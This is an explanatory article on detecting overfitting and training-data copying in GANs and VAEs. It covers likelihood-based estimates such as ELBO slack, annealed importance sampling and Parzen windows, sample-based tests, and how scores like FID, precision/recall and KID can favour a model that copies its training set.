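# Detecting overfitting in GANs and VAEs from their samples

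## What it means for a generator to overfit

A generative model is a statistical model fitted to a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, so that it can produce new ones. It overfits when it follows those examples so closely that it misrepresents the wider population they came from. For most statistical models, the standard check compares how well the model fits its training data with how well it fits new data. This check is mostly unavailable for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which assign no probabilities to data, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which give only a lower bound on those probabilities. Researchers have therefore built tests that compare a model's output with real data.

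Overfitting can cause harm as well as make a model less useful. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari et al., 2024) points to private information in training sets and to copyright law, under which "substantial similarity" to a training image can help establish infringement. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) gives a medical example, where anyone who releases synthetic patient data needs to know whether the model could produce a near-duplicate of a real patient's record.

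### The two kinds of model

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the GAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a latent code, a vector of random numbers from a simple fixed distribution, into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to label images correctly and adjusting the generator to make the discriminator err. The paper proves that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this game has a single optimum, at which the generator's output has exactly the distribution of the real data and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. But in practice the real data are a finite training set, and by the same argument the optimum for that set is a generator that outputs training examples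 at random. The objective therefore does not rule out copying, and whatever prevents it must come from the limits of the networks and of their training.

A VAE also starts from a latent code, $z$, drawn from a prior distribution $p(z)$ that is usually a standard Gaussian. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, set out the rest. A decoder network turns $z$ into a distribution $p(x|z)$ over data, so the probability density of an image $x$ is $\int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$, an integral over every possible code that has no practical exact solution when the decoder is a neural network. A second network, the encoder, gets round this by mapping each image to a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the codes likely to have produced it. Training then maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

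$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$ from its code. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and it keeps the codes near the prior. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without this term, the encoder could collapse to a deterministic map and the VAE would be an ordinary autoencoder, with large empty regions between its codes. The ELBO never exceeds $\log p(x)$, but the gap between them depends on how good the encoder is.

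$P$ is the unknown distribution behind the real data, and $Q$ is the distribution the model samples from. The training set $T$ contains the real examples used to fit the model. The held-out set $H$ contains real examples from the same source that were not used to fit it, and the generated set $G$ is a batch of samples from $Q$.

### A model simple enough to see through

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, begin with a much older generative model, the kernel density estimator. It puts a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ on each of $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions and averages them. At distance $r$ from its centre, a bump has height

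$$b_\sigma(r)=(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2},$$

so the density the model gives to a point $x$ is

$$q_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\in T}b_\sigma(\|x-t\|).$$

The width is the only thing to choose. The usual guide would be likelihood, the density a model assigns to data. Statisticians nearly always work with its logarithm. Suppose $P$ is uniform between −0.5 and 9.5 and the ten training points are the whole numbers 0 to 9. The table gives the log density at the training point 4 and at 4.5, a new value halfway between two training points.

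| $\sigma$ | log density at 4 (training) | log density at 4.5 (new) | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.29 | −2.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | −0.92 | −12.73 | 11.81 |
| 0.01 | 1.38 | −1,247.92 | 1,249.31 |

The values in the training column have no upper bound. In one dimension, once the bumps no longer overlap, each halving of $\sigma$ doubles their height and adds $\log 2$ to the log-likelihood of every training point. Choosing $\sigma$ by training likelihood therefore drives it to zero and produces a model made of spikes. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the maximum-likelihood fit of any sufficiently rich model, not just a kernel estimator, is a set of point masses on the data. The failure shows in the column for new data, because the log-likelihood of a point at distance $r$ from its nearest bump includes a penalty of $r^2/2\sigma^2$, which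 soon outweighs the gain in height as $\sigma$ shrinks. The generalization gap is the average log-likelihood on $T$ minus the average on $H$, and the classical remedy is to choose a $\sigma$ that keeps this gap small.

Each sample from the model is a randomly chosen training point plus Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, about 99.7% of samples land within 0.03 of a whole number, compared with 6% of fresh draws from $P$. Someone who had $G$, $T$ and $H$ but no formula for $q_\sigma$ could therefore still detect the overfitting. Meehan and colleagues prove that the $\sigma$ with the highest expected log-likelihood on new data is one at which generated points and new points have the same average squared distance to the training points, with nearby training points weighted most heavily. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than that, the samples cluster too tightly around the points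 in $T$. This connection between likelihood and distance is the main reason to hope that samples can be used to detect overfitting when the likelihood is unavailable.

Van den Burg and Williams point out that a pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss a copied training image if the copy is shifted by a few pixels. Most tests therefore pass each image through a trained network and measure distance in its feature space (the coordinates the network assigns), where distance better reflects resemblance. The UCSD ML blog's plain-language account of the data-copying test gives this distance as $\|\phi(x)-\phi(z)\|$, where $\phi$ is the network. How well such a test works is limited by how well $\phi$ captures resemblance.

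### Too much of one kind, or too near the originals

Meehan and colleagues split overfitting in generative models into two failures. The first is over-representation, in which a generated sample is far more likely than a real data point to fall in some region $C$ of the data space, so $Q(C)$ is far above $P(C)$.

A check for this compares the shares of held-out and generated images that fall in $C$. Suppose 500 of 1,000 held-out images do, and 560 of 1,000 generated ones. The null hypothesis is the assumption of no effect, here that $Q(C)=P(C)$. If it holds, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of about 0.022. The observed difference of 0.06 is 2.7 standard deviations, so its z-score is 2.7. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least this large in either direction, here about 0.007. A small p-value is evidence only against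 the null hypothesis, so if that hypothesis is badly chosen, a model can fail the test without having the fault the test is named for.

The second failure is data-copying, in which a model's samples in some region lie systematically closer to the training set than new real data do. More precisely, if we draw one generated point and one new real point at random from the region, the generated point is closer to its nearest training example than the real point is to its own more than half the time. Because the definition depends only on how often generated points are closer, and not on how much closer they are, Meehan and colleagues can estimate that frequency with a rank statistic.

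Over-representation and copying can occur separately, as two hypothetical models show. Let $P$ be an equal mixture of two well-separated Gaussian clusters, and let $Q$ match the left cluster, $C$, perfectly but omit the right one. Then $Q$ grossly over-represents $C$, since $Q(C)$ is 1 and $P(C)$ is one half. But $Q$ does not copy, because generated points and new real points have the same distribution inside $C$, so each is equally likely to be the nearer to $T$. The second model, the copycat, only outputs random members of its training set, which makes it equivalent to a kernel estimator with zero width. It gives each cluster roughly its proper share because $T$ is a random sample from $P$, yet every point it generates lies at distance zero from a training example.

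Meehan and colleagues call the two failures orthogonal, meaning that a model can show either without the other. This holds when the regions are large. If $C$ is instead a tiny ball around one training example, the copycat puts at least $1/n$ of its probability where $P$ puts almost none, so at that scale copying is over-representation. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) bases its definition of copying on this fact. It defines a sample as a copy if the sample falls in a small ball around a training point and the model gives that ball several times the probability that the real distribution does.

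### Failures that look similar

Mode collapse, the best-known fault of GANs, is easily confused with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of it in the original GAN paper as "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many latent codes to the same output. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, still call it a fundamental challenge, and they distinguish dropping whole kinds of data from losing variety within a kind. In one of their experiments, where the real data lay on a ring, a GAN with a standard stabilising penalty could reach nearly the whole ring but bunched its samples on parts of it. It scored 0.948 on recall, which measures how much of the real data's range the generator can reach, but only 0.372 on coverage, which measures how much of the real data has generated samples around it.

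Dropping one kind of data necessarily over-represents others, since the probabilities must sum to one. Neither type of collapse involves a training example, though. A generator that produces only one invented face has collapsed completely without copying any training example. If that face is a typical one, it may lie nearer the training set than most new faces do, in which case the generator is data-copying under the 2020 definition. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) raise this objection in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, arguing that a model can concentrate where real data are dense without ever having had access to $T$.

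Reproduction is narrower than overfitting. It means that a generator outputs a near-duplicate of a particular training example. Majhi and Bagchi counted a sample as a copy if it came within a quarter of the typical spacing between neighbouring real images. None of the thirteen VAEs and GANs they tested, with training sets of 50 to 50,000 images, produced a copy. But for three of them, the real image nearest to a generated one was a training image rather than a held-out one more often than chance would explain. At the significance level they used, thirteen tests should give fewer than one false positive on average, so at least some of this bias toward the training set is probably real. Majhi and Bagchi accept the bias as a sign of overfitting, because such a model depends on its particular training images, but they deny that it is copying. A reader who hears only that a model "failed a memorization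 test" could easily confuse the two.

A model can also reproduce an image without overfitting. The true distribution of pictures titled "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" contains little besides Hokusai's print, so an image generator that returns the print when prompted with that title has generalized correctly. Ross and colleagues call this data-driven memorization. They include duplicated training images in the category, because an image that keeps recurring in the source has positive probability of its own. Comparing training and test likelihood cannot reveal this kind of memorization, though a copyright holder would still object to it.

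### Output or procedure

These definitions all describe the distribution a model ends up with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues explicitly define copying as a property of $Q$, whatever algorithm produced it. The kernel estimator's formula contains every training point, but under their definition it copies nothing once its output converges to $P$, which happens with a suitable width and enough data. With too little data, it can copy a good deal. They prove that for any sample size and any width, there is some data distribution on which, with probability at least one third, at least a tenth of the estimator's output consists of copies.

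van den Burg and Williams tie the word to training. They describe overfitting as a global property of a model that typically appears when training runs too long or with too high a learning rate, so that a gap opens between training and test performance. Memorization they keep separate, and define by retraining without the example in question. In their experiments with VAEs it could set in early in training, so it need not be a product of overtraining. Someone holding only $G$, $T$ and $H$ cannot apply this definition, because it depends on what the same procedure would have produced from different data.

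Another way to test the training procedure is to train two models on disjoint sets of real images and see whether they agree. Earlier experiments did this with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. With enough training images, the two models turned the same starting noise into almost the same face, but with few, each returned images from its own training set. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) builds on these experiments and shows mathematically, for simple linear models, that such agreement can arise before the models have found the main direction in which the data vary. Two models that miss the same modes could also agree closely, so agreement is better evidence that the models haven't memorized their training images than that they fit the data well.

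Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that the generalization gap reveals little about generative behaviour. They trained diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and measured the distance from the generated images, taken as a set, to the training images and to test images. The two distances stayed nearly equal even as a model went from making new pictures to making copies. Geometry explains this, because two large samples from the same source lie close together, so a set of images near one is also near the other. Marion and Wu would rather score novelty, the absence of copies, separately from fidelity, closeness to the real distribution, since copies can have high fidelity and pure noise is novel. Their case against the gap between training and test loss is weaker. The two losses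 did diverge around the time copying began, and Marion and Wu use that divergence to date its onset. They object that the loss is a poor guide to how good the pictures look.

The theoretical paper *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) separates the ideas further. It analyses a simplified diffusion model whose training can be followed exactly. The training loss can fall to nearly zero while the samples reproduce none of the training data. The model copies its training data only at the very end of training, when it reaches the exact minimum of its objective. Before then, as the training loss approaches zero, the model loses the correlations in the data that it had learned earlier, and on new inputs it does no better than a model of pure noise.

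## Why likelihood does not settle the question for GANs and VAEs

The gap between training and held-out log-likelihood immediately revealed overfitting in the kernel estimator. For a VAE, we can compute only a bound on the log-likelihood. A GAN has no explicit density, so computing the gap requires constructing one first.

### The slack in a VAE's bound

A VAE's decoder determines more than the images it produces. Together with the prior, it also determines the posterior $p(z|x)$, the distribution over codes that could have produced a given image $x$. The encoder's $q(z|x)$ is an approximation to this posterior. For every code $z$, $p(x)=p(x,z)/p(z|x)$. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting $\log q(z|x)$, gives

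$$\log p(x)=\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}+\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z|x)}.$$

The left side does not contain $z$, so averaging both sides over codes drawn from the encoder leaves it unchanged:

$$\log p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)).$$

The first term on the right is the ELBO, since writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(x|z)\,p(z)$ splits it into the reconstruction term and the divergence from the prior. The second term is the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO. It is never negative and is zero only when the encoder matches the posterior exactly.

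Now average over the training set $T$ and the held-out set $H$, with $\ell$ for the mean log-likelihood and $s$ for the mean slack:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_T-\mathrm{ELBO}_H=(\ell_T-\ell_H)+(s_H-s_T).$$

Suppose the log-likelihoods are −85 nats on training images and −87 on held-out ones, and the slacks are 3 and 6. The ELBOs are then −88 and −93, a gap of 5 nats, but only 2 of those come from the decoder. The other 3 arise because the encoder approximates the posterior less well for images it has not seen. This does not affect what the VAE generates, because sampling uses only the prior and the decoder. If the slacks were instead 6 and 3, the ELBOs would be −91 and −90, which would hide the decoder's overfitting.

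In practice, the slack in a VAE's likelihood bound is large enough to matter. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divided it into two parts. One part remains even with the best Gaussian for each image, because the true posterior is not Gaussian. The other, the amortization gap, arises because a single network predicts the Gaussian for every image and does not find the best one for each. On training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the total was 2.8 nats, about half of it from amortization. On a version of CIFAR-10 with one bit per colour channel, it was 52 nats, 37 of them from amortization. They also tracked both parts during training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model they tried.

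In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) separated the encoder's overfitting from the decoder's. They trained a VAE on black-and-white MNIST for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and its ELBO on test images got steadily worse. Then they froze the decoder and trained the encoder on the test images. This is a valid test because every choice of $q$ gives a lower bound on the same $\log p(x)$, so a better encoder can only tighten the bound. Most of the decline vanished, and the rest was due to slight overfitting of the decoder. Yet *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) defines the generalization gap as the training ELBO minus the test ELBO, which mixes encoder and decoder overfitting. The two networks do train together, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that restricting the encoder can also keep the decoder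 from overfitting, but the size of the ELBO gap is still a poor measure of how much the decoder has overfit.

Meehan and colleagues ran into the opposite problem. They trained twenty VAEs on 50,000 MNIST digits, raising the latent dimension from 5 to 100 in steps of five and widening the hidden layers along with it. Their distance-based test indicated underfitting in the narrow models and data-copying in the wide ones, but the ELBO gap did not respond to either. They tentatively suggest that this may be because the ELBO is only a lower bound.

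For that explanation to work, the slack on held-out images would have to fall relative to the slack on training images as the models widened, by enough to cancel the decoders' overfitting. Cremer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues saw the held-out slack rise relative to the training slack, although they followed single models through training rather than comparing models of different widths. The likelihood gap itself may also have been flat, with samples moving closer to the training set without changing it. Meehan and colleagues had no likelihood estimates that could decide between these explanations. The held-out ELBO was still somewhat informative, since it peaked among the models for which their test found neither copying nor underfitting.

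### A GAN has no density until someone adds noise

A VAE's decoder outputs a distribution over images, so every image has some positive density. A GAN's generator outputs exactly one image for each code. If the code is 50 random numbers and the image has 784 pixels, the generator's possible images lie on a surface of at most 50 dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space. Density is probability per unit of volume, and this surface has no volume. So the density at any image can be either infinite or exactly zero, as Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) explain in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*.

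A held-out image will almost never lie exactly on the surface of images that a GAN can generate, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, searched for the closest match that several modern GANs could produce to each training image and found that most training images lie off the surface too. The training and held-out log-likelihoods are therefore both minus infinity, and the gap between them is undefined.

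The usual repair is to assume that the generator $g$ adds Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to every pixel. The density is then

$$p_\sigma(x)=\int \mathcal{N}(x;\,g(z),\,\sigma^2 I)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

which is finite and positive everywhere. But the noise is no part of the GAN, and its width changes the answer. Take a generator that turns a standard Gaussian number $z$ into the point $(z,0)$ in the plane, so that its surface is the horizontal axis. Let one training point lie at the origin and one new point 0.1 above it. With $\sigma=1$, the training point's log density is higher by 0.005. With $\sigma=0.1$ the difference is 0.5, and with $\sigma=0.01$ it is 50. Nothing about the generator has changed, yet its likelihood gap can be negligible or enormous.

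Wu and colleagues chose the width that worked best on validation images. Friedman and Weiss set the noise variance to the generator's mean squared error in reconstructing training images, which maximises the likelihood of the training data. Wu and colleagues also checked how much the choice mattered by letting the width vary from image to image. This raised the log-likelihoods of their GANs and related models by between 39 and 91 nats. For their larger GAN, the log-likelihood of the training images went from 3 nats below that of the validation images to 9 nats above. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but the change of sign with the noise model is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a small gap.

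### Parzen windows

Even with the noise, we still have to compute the integral. The simplest method is to build a kernel density estimator with kernels centered on the samples in the generated set $G$ rather than on those in $T$. Its density at a test image is called a Parzen window estimate. The original GAN paper used this estimate, and for some years it was the standard way to score such models.

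Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, showed that Parzen window estimates of log-likelihood can be badly wrong. They first fitted a Gaussian distribution to image patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, a case where they knew the true log-likelihood. Even with a very large number of samples, the estimate stayed far from the true value. They then tested whether the estimates could still rank models correctly. They ran k-means, which groups similar images and averages each group, on the MNIST training set to obtain 10,000 average digits. A "model" that output one of these averages at random scored 313 nats, higher than both real training images used in place of a model's samples (243) and the original GAN (225).

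The true log-likelihood of the k-means model is minus infinity, since it gives no probability to anything but its 10,000 stored pictures. It probably scores highest because k-means places its averages to keep the squared distance to the data small, and the score depends on little else when bumps are sparse in a space of 784 dimensions. This is worse than random error for detecting overfitting, because the estimate gave its highest score to a lookup table built from the training set.

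### Annealed importance sampling

With a Parzen window, very few codes drawn from the prior produce anything similar to a particular image, and the rest add almost nothing to the average. Importance sampling draws codes from a distribution that favors those likely to produce similar images, then weights each one to correct for this. The ideal distribution would be the exact posterior. As *Classical methods for modern applications* (2026) notes, every weight would then equal $p(x)$ and the estimate would have no variance, but computing the posterior is as hard as computing the likelihood.

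For a VAE, the codes can be drawn from the encoder instead. Averaging the weights of $k$ such codes and then taking the logarithm gives the importance-weighted bound. *Convergence of Multi-Level Markov Chain Monte Carlo Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2026) restates the bound's main property, that it never falls as $k$ grows and never exceeds $\log p(x)$. A GAN has no encoder, but annealed importance sampling does not need one. It moves from the prior ($\beta=0$) to the posterior ($\beta=1$) through a long series of intermediate distributions proportional to $p(z)\,p_\sigma(x|z)^\beta$.

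1. Draw a code $z$ from the prior and give it a weight of 1.
2. Raise $\beta$ slightly, and multiply the weight by $p_\sigma(x|z)$ to the power of that increase.
3. Move the code by a random step that leaves the distribution for the current $\beta$ unchanged. Wu and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which steers the step with gradients taken through the generator.
4. Repeat the last two steps until $\beta$ reaches 1. The final weight is an unbiased estimate of $p(x)$.
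5. Average the weights from several independent runs, or chains, and take the logarithm.

Each reweighting in annealed importance sampling is reliable because neighbouring distributions are nearly the same. With no intermediate distributions, the method reduces to a Parzen window. Because the logarithm is concave, an unbiased estimate of $p(x)$ gives an estimate of $\log p(x)$ that is too low on average. The chance that this estimate is too high by more than $b$ nats is below $e^{-b}$.

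Running the chain backwards from a true posterior sample gives an upper bound in the same way. Such a sample is available only for images the model generated, where it is the code that produced the image, so Wu and colleagues compared the two bounds on generated images. The bounds were within about 1.5 nats of each other for five of their six networks and about 10 nats apart for the larger GAN. These results do not guarantee the same accuracy on real images.

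The six networks came from training two decoders, with 10 and 50 latent dimensions, each as a VAE, a GAN, and a generative moment matching network (GMMN), which learns by matching statistics of the generated and real data. All were trained on 50,000 MNIST digits and had Gaussian noise of fixed width. For each of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, Wu and colleagues ran 16 chains with 10,000 intermediate distributions. The log-likelihoods are positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

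| Model | Training | Test | Difference | Parzen, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 1,298.8 | 991.4 | 307.4 | 351.2 |
| GAN-50 | 648.3 | 627.3 | 21.0 | 300.3 |
| GMMN-50 | 607.3 | 593.5 | 13.8 | 277.2 |
| VAE-10 | 791.0 | 705.4 | 85.7 | 408.7 |
| GAN-10 | 346.6 | 328.8 | 17.9 | 259.7 |
| GMMN-10 | 358.9 | 346.7 | 12.3 | 262.7 |

The values in the Parzen column are hundreds of nats too low for the larger models, and they rank VAE-50 below VAE-10 even though VAE-50 is better by 286 nats.

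Wu and colleagues concluded that their GANs did not memorize training images, contrary to a common suspicion at the time about why GANs produced sharp pictures. GAN-50's training and test likelihoods stayed nearly identical throughout training, and the final difference of 21 nats is no larger than the uncertainty in the training likelihood alone. The method's downward bias is unlikely to undermine this conclusion, because if the bias is larger for unfamiliar images, the true gap is even smaller than the measured one.

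Average log-likelihoods over 1,000 images can rule out only widespread memorization. Suppose a generator copied 100 of its 50,000 training images, and the log-likelihood of each copied image rose by 1,000 nats. The training average would rise by only 2 nats, which is well within the noise.

The VAE results are harder to interpret. VAE-50 had by far the largest gap, 307 nats, but also the highest test likelihood, 364 nats above GAN-50. Choosing a model by the size of its gap would have meant rejecting the one that best predicted new digits. Wu and colleagues noticed that VAE-50's importance-weighted bound on held-out images began to fall after 200 epochs while the annealed estimate held steady, and they inferred that the encoder was overfitting most. By the end of training, the importance-weighted bound was 165 nats too low on test images. But the annealed estimates in the table started from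 the prior and did not use the encoder, so the gap must come from the decoder, apart from any error in the estimates. The encoder may have overfitted more than the decoder late in training, but the decoder also overfitted substantially.

These were small networks on an easy dataset. Friedman and Weiss applied the method to much stronger GANs, including BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL's test log-likelihood was −7.27 bits per dimension, compared with −2.99 for a diffusion model whose images scored slightly worse on the standard measure of quality. The crude noise model may explain some of that difference. Wu and colleagues mention a VAE that could adjust its own noise and reached at least 2,200 nats on MNIST, more than double VAE-50's test score.

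Another of Friedman and Weiss's results is more directly relevant to memorization. They compared the average log-likelihoods that each GAN gave to its own samples and to its training images, and in every case the two averages differed by more than chance would explain. A copycat's samples are training images, so its two averages would agree. These GANs had therefore not memorized their training sets wholesale, although, as with Wu's result, the comparison would not have detected a few copied images.

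### When samples are the only option

Meehan and colleagues motivate their test by arguing that VAEs and GANs do not offer exact, tractable likelihoods, so any method for assessing them "must be based only on the samples produced". The premise is correct, but for a different reason in each case. A VAE has a well-defined likelihood, as *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) points out, and the only difficulty is computing it. A GAN has no likelihood until someone chooses a noise model.

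Anyone who has the model's weights can estimate its likelihood well, even if the exact value cannot be computed. Annealed importance sampling does this for both GANs and VAEs. For VAEs, another option is the refitted encoder of Zhang and colleagues. *Tight Bounds for Jensen's Gap with Applications to Variational Inference* (2025) also describes how to get upper and lower bounds on a VAE's log-likelihood from encoder samples. These bounds are tight only if there are enough samples and the importance weights are roughly log-normal.

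*Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (Feiszli, 2017) avoids the added noise by measuring density on the surface formed by the generator's outputs, as probability per unit of surface rather than of volume. This density is $p(z)$ divided by the product of the nonzero singular values of the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent number. The singular values are the factors by which the generator stretches small regions of latent space. The paper compares a VAE trained on 100 MNIST digits with an identical one trained on 60,000. Along paths between two training digits of the same class, the VAE trained on 100 digits had almost all its density at the two ends, while the other kept substantial density in between. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) instead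 gets a density on a GAN's surface by training an encoder for the GAN and fitting a second model to the encoder's outputs.

These estimates take a lot of computation. Wu's settings require about 100,000 gradient steps per chain, with 16 chains per image. Friedman and Weiss cut this to about 5,000 steps and four chains, after checking that most estimates had levelled off by then. Cremer and colleagues used their simplified CIFAR-10 because they could not validate the estimates on the original images in a reasonable time. For a VAE, starting the chains from the encoder's approximate posterior instead of the prior reduces the number of intermediate distributions needed by about 90%.

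Meehan and colleagues are right when an outside auditor can only request images from a model, because none of these methods works with that access. Annealed importance sampling has to choose latent codes and follow gradients through the generator, and Feiszli's density needs the generator's Jacobian. Searching for the latent code that best reproduces a given training image usually requires gradients through the generator too. The auditor can estimate likelihood only with some form of Parzen window, an idea that feature likelihood divergence later revived in feature space.

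They also assume that a likelihood, if available, would show whether a model overfits. This is true for the kernel estimator, but in general a likelihood can miss both over-representation and data-copying.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give an example of over-representation that likelihood does not detect. Real data often lie on or near a thin surface, and a flexible density can reach any likelihood by concentrating there, even if it spreads its probability over the surface wrongly. In their simplest case, the data equal −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, and the model puts a narrow Gaussian bump on each value, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The wrong weights lower the average log-likelihood by 0.58 nats, but halving the width of the bumps raises it by 0.69. Because new data take the same two values, the held-out likelihood rises with the training likelihood, and no gap opens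 between them.

Likelihood can also fail to reveal copying. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that draws from a good model 1% of the time and from a bad one 99% of the time. Its log-likelihood on any image is at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, below the good model's, which is negligible compared with the differences of thousands of nats between models of CIFAR-10. Suppose the bad model stores every training image shifted by two pixels and outputs these copies with imperceptible noise. The copies usually differ greatly from the originals in pixel values, so they add almost nothing to the density at the training images themselves. Training and held-out log-likelihood both stay within 4.61 nats of the good model's, and the gap between them looks normal, even though 99% of the mixture's samples are near-duplicates of training images.

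## Scores that compare generated and real samples as wholes

An auditor who can only request images can still test whether the generated set $G$ as a whole resembles a set of real images. Most published rankings of GANs use scores of this kind. In *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, Borji (2018) reviewed more than 24 quantitative measures and argued that a good one should "undermine trivial models such as the memory GAN", another name for the copycat. But several of the best-known scores rank the copycat above real GANs.

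### Fréchet Inception Distance

The standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps two summaries of each set: the mean $\mu$ of its feature vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With subscripts $r$ for real images and $g$ for generated ones,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

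Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

For one-dimensional data with standard deviations $s_r$ and $s_g$, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(s_r-s_g)^2$. In the earlier example, $P$ is uniform between −0.5 and 9.5 and the training points are the whole numbers 0 to 9. $P$ and a copycat's output both have mean 4.5, and their standard deviations are 2.887 and 2.872, so the copycat's distance from $P$ is 0.0002. A model that draws from $P$ correctly and then adds 0.1 to every draw has a distance of 0.01, almost fifty times larger, although it copies nothing. The copycat does better because FID depends only on averages, and the copycat's averages come from real data.

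The usual FID protocol for CIFAR-10 compares 50,000 generated images with the 50,000 training images. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, point out that a model that copies the training set would score a perfect 0. They found that it still beat the best models of the time when they measured FID against test images. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, found the same pattern. Their GAN had an FID of 38.6 against both training and test images, while outputting the training set gave 0.51 against training images and 5.63 against test images. Copying also gave a higher Inception Score, an older measure, with 11.3 compared to the GAN's 6.49. The Inception Score uses no real images and is high when a classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels are varied.

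The copycat does well on test images because its only error is the small difference between the averages of a finite training set and those of $P$. A larger training set shrinks that difference but doesn't remove a GAN's own errors. A later variant of FID adds a penalty for memorized samples.

### Precision and recall

Unrealistic images and missing kinds of image both raise FID, so a bad score does not reveal which fault a model has. Precision and recall separate the two. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues pooled the real and generated images, grouped them into clusters with k-means, and compared the shares of the two sets in each cluster. If cluster $i$ holds a share $P_i$ of the real images and $Q_i$ of the generated ones, then precision $\alpha$ and recall $\beta$ are

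$$\alpha(\lambda)=\sum_i\min(\lambda P_i,\,Q_i),\qquad \beta(\lambda)=\sum_i\min(P_i,\,Q_i/\lambda).$$

Varying $\lambda$ from near zero to very large values traces out a curve. For the earlier model that matches one of two equal clusters and omits the other, $P=(0.5,0.5)$ and $Q=(1,0)$. At $\lambda=2$ its precision is 1, because everything it generates is realistic, and its recall is 0.5, because half of the real data is missing from its output. No value of $\lambda$ raises recall further. For the copycat, $Q_i$ equals $P_i$ apart from sampling error, so precision and recall are both about 1 at $\lambda=1$, the best possible result.

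A newer version, by Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), replaces the clusters with balls. Each real image is the centre of a ball that reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated images. Every copy lies at the centre of a training image's ball, so the copycat's precision against $T$ is 1. Against $H$, the copycat scores about as well as a fresh batch of real images would.

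### Maximum mean discrepancy

Kernel maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares similarities between pairs of images. A kernel $k(x,y)$ gives each pair a similarity. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from $P$ and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y').$$

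This is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

Whether MMD can detect a copycat depends on the kernel. The Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, applies the cubic kernel $(1+x^\top y/d)^3$ to Inception features with $d$ dimensions. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, expand this kernel and get

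$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{3}{d}\|\Delta\mu\|^2+\frac{3}{d^2}\|\Delta M_2\|^2+\frac{1}{d^3}\|\Delta M_3\|^2,$$

where $\Delta\mu$, $\Delta M_2$ and $\Delta M_3$ are the differences between the two distributions in their means, in the average products of pairs of features, and in the average products of triples. KID therefore compares three sets of averages, and a copycat matches all of them up to sampling error.

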